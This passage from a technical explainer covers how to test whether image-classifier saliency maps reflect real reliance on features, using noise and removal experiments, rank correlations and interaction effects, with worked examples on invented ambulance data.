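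The denominator of RFS is the largest gap possible for a model with that average accuracy. For example, a model with accuracies of 60 per cent under foreground noise and 80 per cent under background noise has an RFS of 0.33. A model with accuracies of 90 and 96 per cent has a smaller gap but a higher RFS, 0.43, because the largest possible gap at its average accuracy is only 14 points, compared with 60 for the first model.

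All the models were more than 90 per cent accurate on clean images, but their RFS differed widely. ResNets, a common type of convolutional network, had a much lower RFS when trained to resist adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations designed to fool a classifier. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work had linked vulnerability to such changes with reliance on backgrounds. Transformers became relatively more sensitive to the foreground as the noise grew stronger, so testing at a single noise level could have given a misleading comparison with ResNets.

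Grad-CAM maps did not show these differences between models. When Moayeri and colleagues measured the overlap between each model's maps and the object outlines, the average IoU was similar across models. An analyst who compared only overlap scores would have concluded that the models relied on the object about equally. The study tried only Grad-CAM, so other saliency methods might have done better.

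The maps were more useful for finding hypotheses. The researchers sorted photographs by how much brighter the map was on the object than on the background, then inspected those with the lowest values. For ships, the maps highlighted water and coasts, and many models were also unusually sensitive to noise added to the background. The two results are consistent, but the noise covered the whole background. To test reliance on water specifically, someone would have to outline the water and alter only that region.

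Equal noise at every pixel disturbs a large region more in total than a small one, so the researchers repeated the test with the same total noise in each region and got nearly the same results. The object often remains recognisable under the noise, however, so the test measures how well a model performs when the object is grainy. That is related to the model's reliance on the object, but it isn't the same as testing the model with the object removed.

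They also replaced entire backgrounds with grey. Adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR, a network that had learned its features without labels, lost the most accuracy. The researchers then retrained only the final layer of each model on the greyed images. After that, transformers classified these images about as well as ordinary photographs, but the other networks did not. Unfamiliarity with grey backgrounds therefore doesn't fully explain the other networks' losses, at least for the features their earlier layers had learned.

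### Training a model to look inside the box

*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a vision-language model by rewarding it for the share of its saliency that fell inside a human-annotated box around the part of the picture needed to answer the question. This energy share rose from 19 per cent in the original model to 30 per cent, and the pointing score rose from 24 to 39 per cent. Both scores would be expected to rise even if only the maps had changed, because the reward was calculated from the maps.

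The researchers therefore also measured accuracy after adding noise inside and outside the boxes, at two strengths. With the weaker noise inside the boxes, the trained model's accuracy fell 16.4 percentage points, from 74.4 to 58.0 per cent, while the original model's fell 10.0 points, from 70.8 to 60.8. These results are better evidence than the maps are that training made the model rely more on the boxed regions.

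Gong and colleagues also write that background noise harmed the trained model less than the original, but their figures don't support this. Both models lost 15.4 points with the stronger noise, and the trained model lost slightly more than the original with the weaker noise. The results suggest that the model came to rely more on the boxed regions without relying less on everything else. The comparison also doesn't control for the size of the altered region, and a box around a short piece of text covers far less of the picture than the background does.

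### Comparing box saliency with measured drops

An analyst who has measured both box saliency and $D$ can check how well one predicts the other. In this invented example, the values are averages over 60 photographs that a classifier labels "ambulance". All the maps share one scale, and the analyst averaged the results over two fills.

| Feature | Box saliency (rank) | Drop, feature altered | Drop, controls altered | $D$ (rank) |
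|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettering | 0.51 (1) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 (5) |
| Emergency light | 0.42 (2) | 2.2 | 0.1 | 2.1 (1) |
| Stripe | 0.35 (3) | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 (2) |
| Window | 0.15 (4) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 (4) |
| White side panel | 0.08 (5) | 2.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 (3) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). If $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of features, then

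$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6(16 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 4)}{5 \times 24} = -0.1$$

Without the controls, the side panel would have shown the largest drop and the correlation would have been −0.6. Neither correlation is precise, because with five features only a perfect match or a perfect reversal would be statistically significant. The individual rows are more informative. Lights, stripes and windows are in the same order in both columns, and the disagreement comes entirely from the lettering and the side panel.

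If the lettering is bright in the saliency map but altering it has no effect beyond the controls, the saliency method may be highlighting the sharp edges of the letters. The analyst can check this by computing the same map for a network with random weights. The classifier may also have enough other evidence to give the same output without the lettering. Or the edit may have failed, for instance if blurring left a dark band that the classifier treats as text. A different result with a second fill would suggest that the edit was the problem.

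The side panel is dim in the saliency map, but altering it lowers the score by 1.4 more than altering the controls. Averaging may hide the panel's importance, since a large area can have a large total effect even if each pixel has little saliency. Gradient saturation could also make it dim. Alternatively, a large patch in the middle of the vehicle may make it look like another vehicle, and the drop would then come from what the edit added. The analyst could check whether another class's score rises, and whether the drop remains when the panel's shade of white changes only slightly.

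*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) makes the same comparison for a real classifier that explains each answer as a sum of contributions from parts of the image. In an ordinary version of the network, the claimed contributions were poor predictors of the effect of removing a part's pixels, with a rank correlation of 0.31. In a version that prevents information from passing between parts, the correlation was 0.90. Both versions used the same parts, so the way the parts were defined didn't cause the difference.

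The difference arose because, in the ordinary version, a part kept 81 to 95 per cent of its evidence after its own pixels were removed. That evidence had come from other parts of the picture through the network's attention. Grad-CAM may have a similar problem because each cell in the late layer it uses combines information from a wide area, so a bright cell over the stripe may partly reflect the lights above it.

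### When either feature is enough

A drop of zero, like a low box saliency, can mean that another feature is enough by itself. To check whether the lights make up for a missing stripe, the analyst needs four versions of the photograph: the original, one without the stripe, one without the lights and one without either. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the drops from removing each feature alone, and $R_{AB}$ is the drop from removing both, the interaction is

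$$I = R_{AB} - R_A - R_B$$

These invented scores are the ambulance score minus the van score, so the classifier answers "ambulance" when the number is positive.

| Classifier | Original | No stripe | No lights | Neither | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature is enough | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 | −0.5 | 4.2 |
| Each adds separately | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Both are necessary | 4.0 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −4.2 |

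All three classifiers give the original image the same score, and their scores also match when both features are removed. Only removing one feature at a time distinguishes them. Controls for removing both features should also use two patches, because two patches disturb the image more than one.

Using probabilities instead of scores can make features look redundant when they are not. For the classifier in which each feature adds separately to the score, the probability of "ambulance" is 98 per cent for the original image, 88 per cent without the stripe, 82 per cent without the lights and 38 per cent without either. The separate drops are about 10 and 16 points, but the joint drop is 60. The interaction therefore appears to be 34 points, although it is zero when measured in scores.

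Redundancy may explain the small effects found in RIVAL10. When Moayeri and colleagues greyed out one attribute at a time, such as wheels or wings, accuracy usually fell by less than 1 percentage point, and the average drop was only about 3.5 points even in the most affected group of models. They suggest that attributes people find informative aren't very important to the classifiers, but a truck without its wheels still has a cab, a large body and a road beneath it. Accuracy also changes only when the answer does, so it would stay the same if the truck score fell sharply but was still the highest.

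*When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026), a study of fake-speech detection, found that redundancy can also affect whether an explanation agrees with the measured drops. It compared the attention given to 13 layers of a speech network with the rise in errors after removing each layer. The rank correlation was 0.62 on replayed recordings, where the detector branch under study was necessary. On synthetic speech, where that branch was redundant, the correlation was −0.28 and not statistically significant. A poor match between saliency and the effects of single removals may therefore be due to redundancy as much as to a flaw in the map.

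Testing every pair is impractical because 78 features make 3,003 pairs. The presence table can help select pairs that often appear together in photographs of the same class. Another approach is to keep one feature and remove everything else. Dabkowski and Gal distinguish the smallest region that is enough for a confident answer from the smallest region whose removal prevents one. In their example, part of a single seal was enough for more than 90 per cent confidence, but preventing a confident answer required removing a much larger area containing all the evidence for seals. A large difference in size between the two regions suggests that the image contains redundant evidence.

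The results of keep-only tests depend heavily on the fill because it covers most of the picture. In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), the model gave the correct class a probability of 0.34 when the pixels kept from a photograph of a spaniel were placed on a grey background, and 0.93 when they were placed on a blurred copy of the photograph. For a coucal (a bird), the figures were 0.26 and 1.00. Much of the evidence for the correct class apparently came from the blurred surroundings. An analyst who uses blur should also test a fully blurred photograph to see how high the score is without the kept pixels.

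### Adding the drop to the tables

One table can combine the measured drop with the columns from the presence and numeric tables, with one row per feature. The table below uses invented data and assumes that annotators marked every visible feature before seeing a heatmap. The last two columns are medians over the ambulance photographs that show the feature.

| Feature | Share of ambulances | Share of vans | Cramér's V | Box saliency | $D$, ambulance score |
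|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe | 60% | 12% | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.6 |
| Lettering | 70% | 25% | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.0 |
| Grey window | 8% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 1.8 |
| Wheels | 95% | 94% | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.2 |

Lettering looks important in both of the older tables, but removing it alone has no effect, so the next step is to remove it together with the stripe or the lights. Grey windows have a low V because they are rare, but removing one sharply lowers the score. Wheels have almost no association with either class, but removing them lowers the ambulance score. If removing them lowers the van score just as much, the classifier uses wheels to recognise a road vehicle but not to distinguish ambulances from vans.

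The drop is measured only on photographs that contain the feature, so it doesn't show how much the feature matters across the class. To measure that, the analyst can multiply the mean drop by the share of photographs with the feature. If the means equal the medians above, the result is 0.96 for stripes and 0.14 for grey windows. Both numbers are worth reporting because someone debugging a rare failure may care more about the windows.

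Most of the work is in drawing the outlines. Testing five features in each of 300 photographs, with five control regions per feature and two fills, takes 18,000 runs of the classifier. At 100 images per second, that would take three minutes. Dabkowski and Gal exceeded that speed in 2017 with a network about as complex as the commonly used ResNet-50.

Photographs without the feature should have a blank in the drop column, not a 0, because there was nothing to remove. A 0 should mean that the analyst altered the feature and the score fell no further than it did for the controls. For photographs without a stripe, the analyst can run the opposite test by adding a stripe to a moving van and recording how much the ambulance score rises. The control is to add a plain patch of the same size instead.
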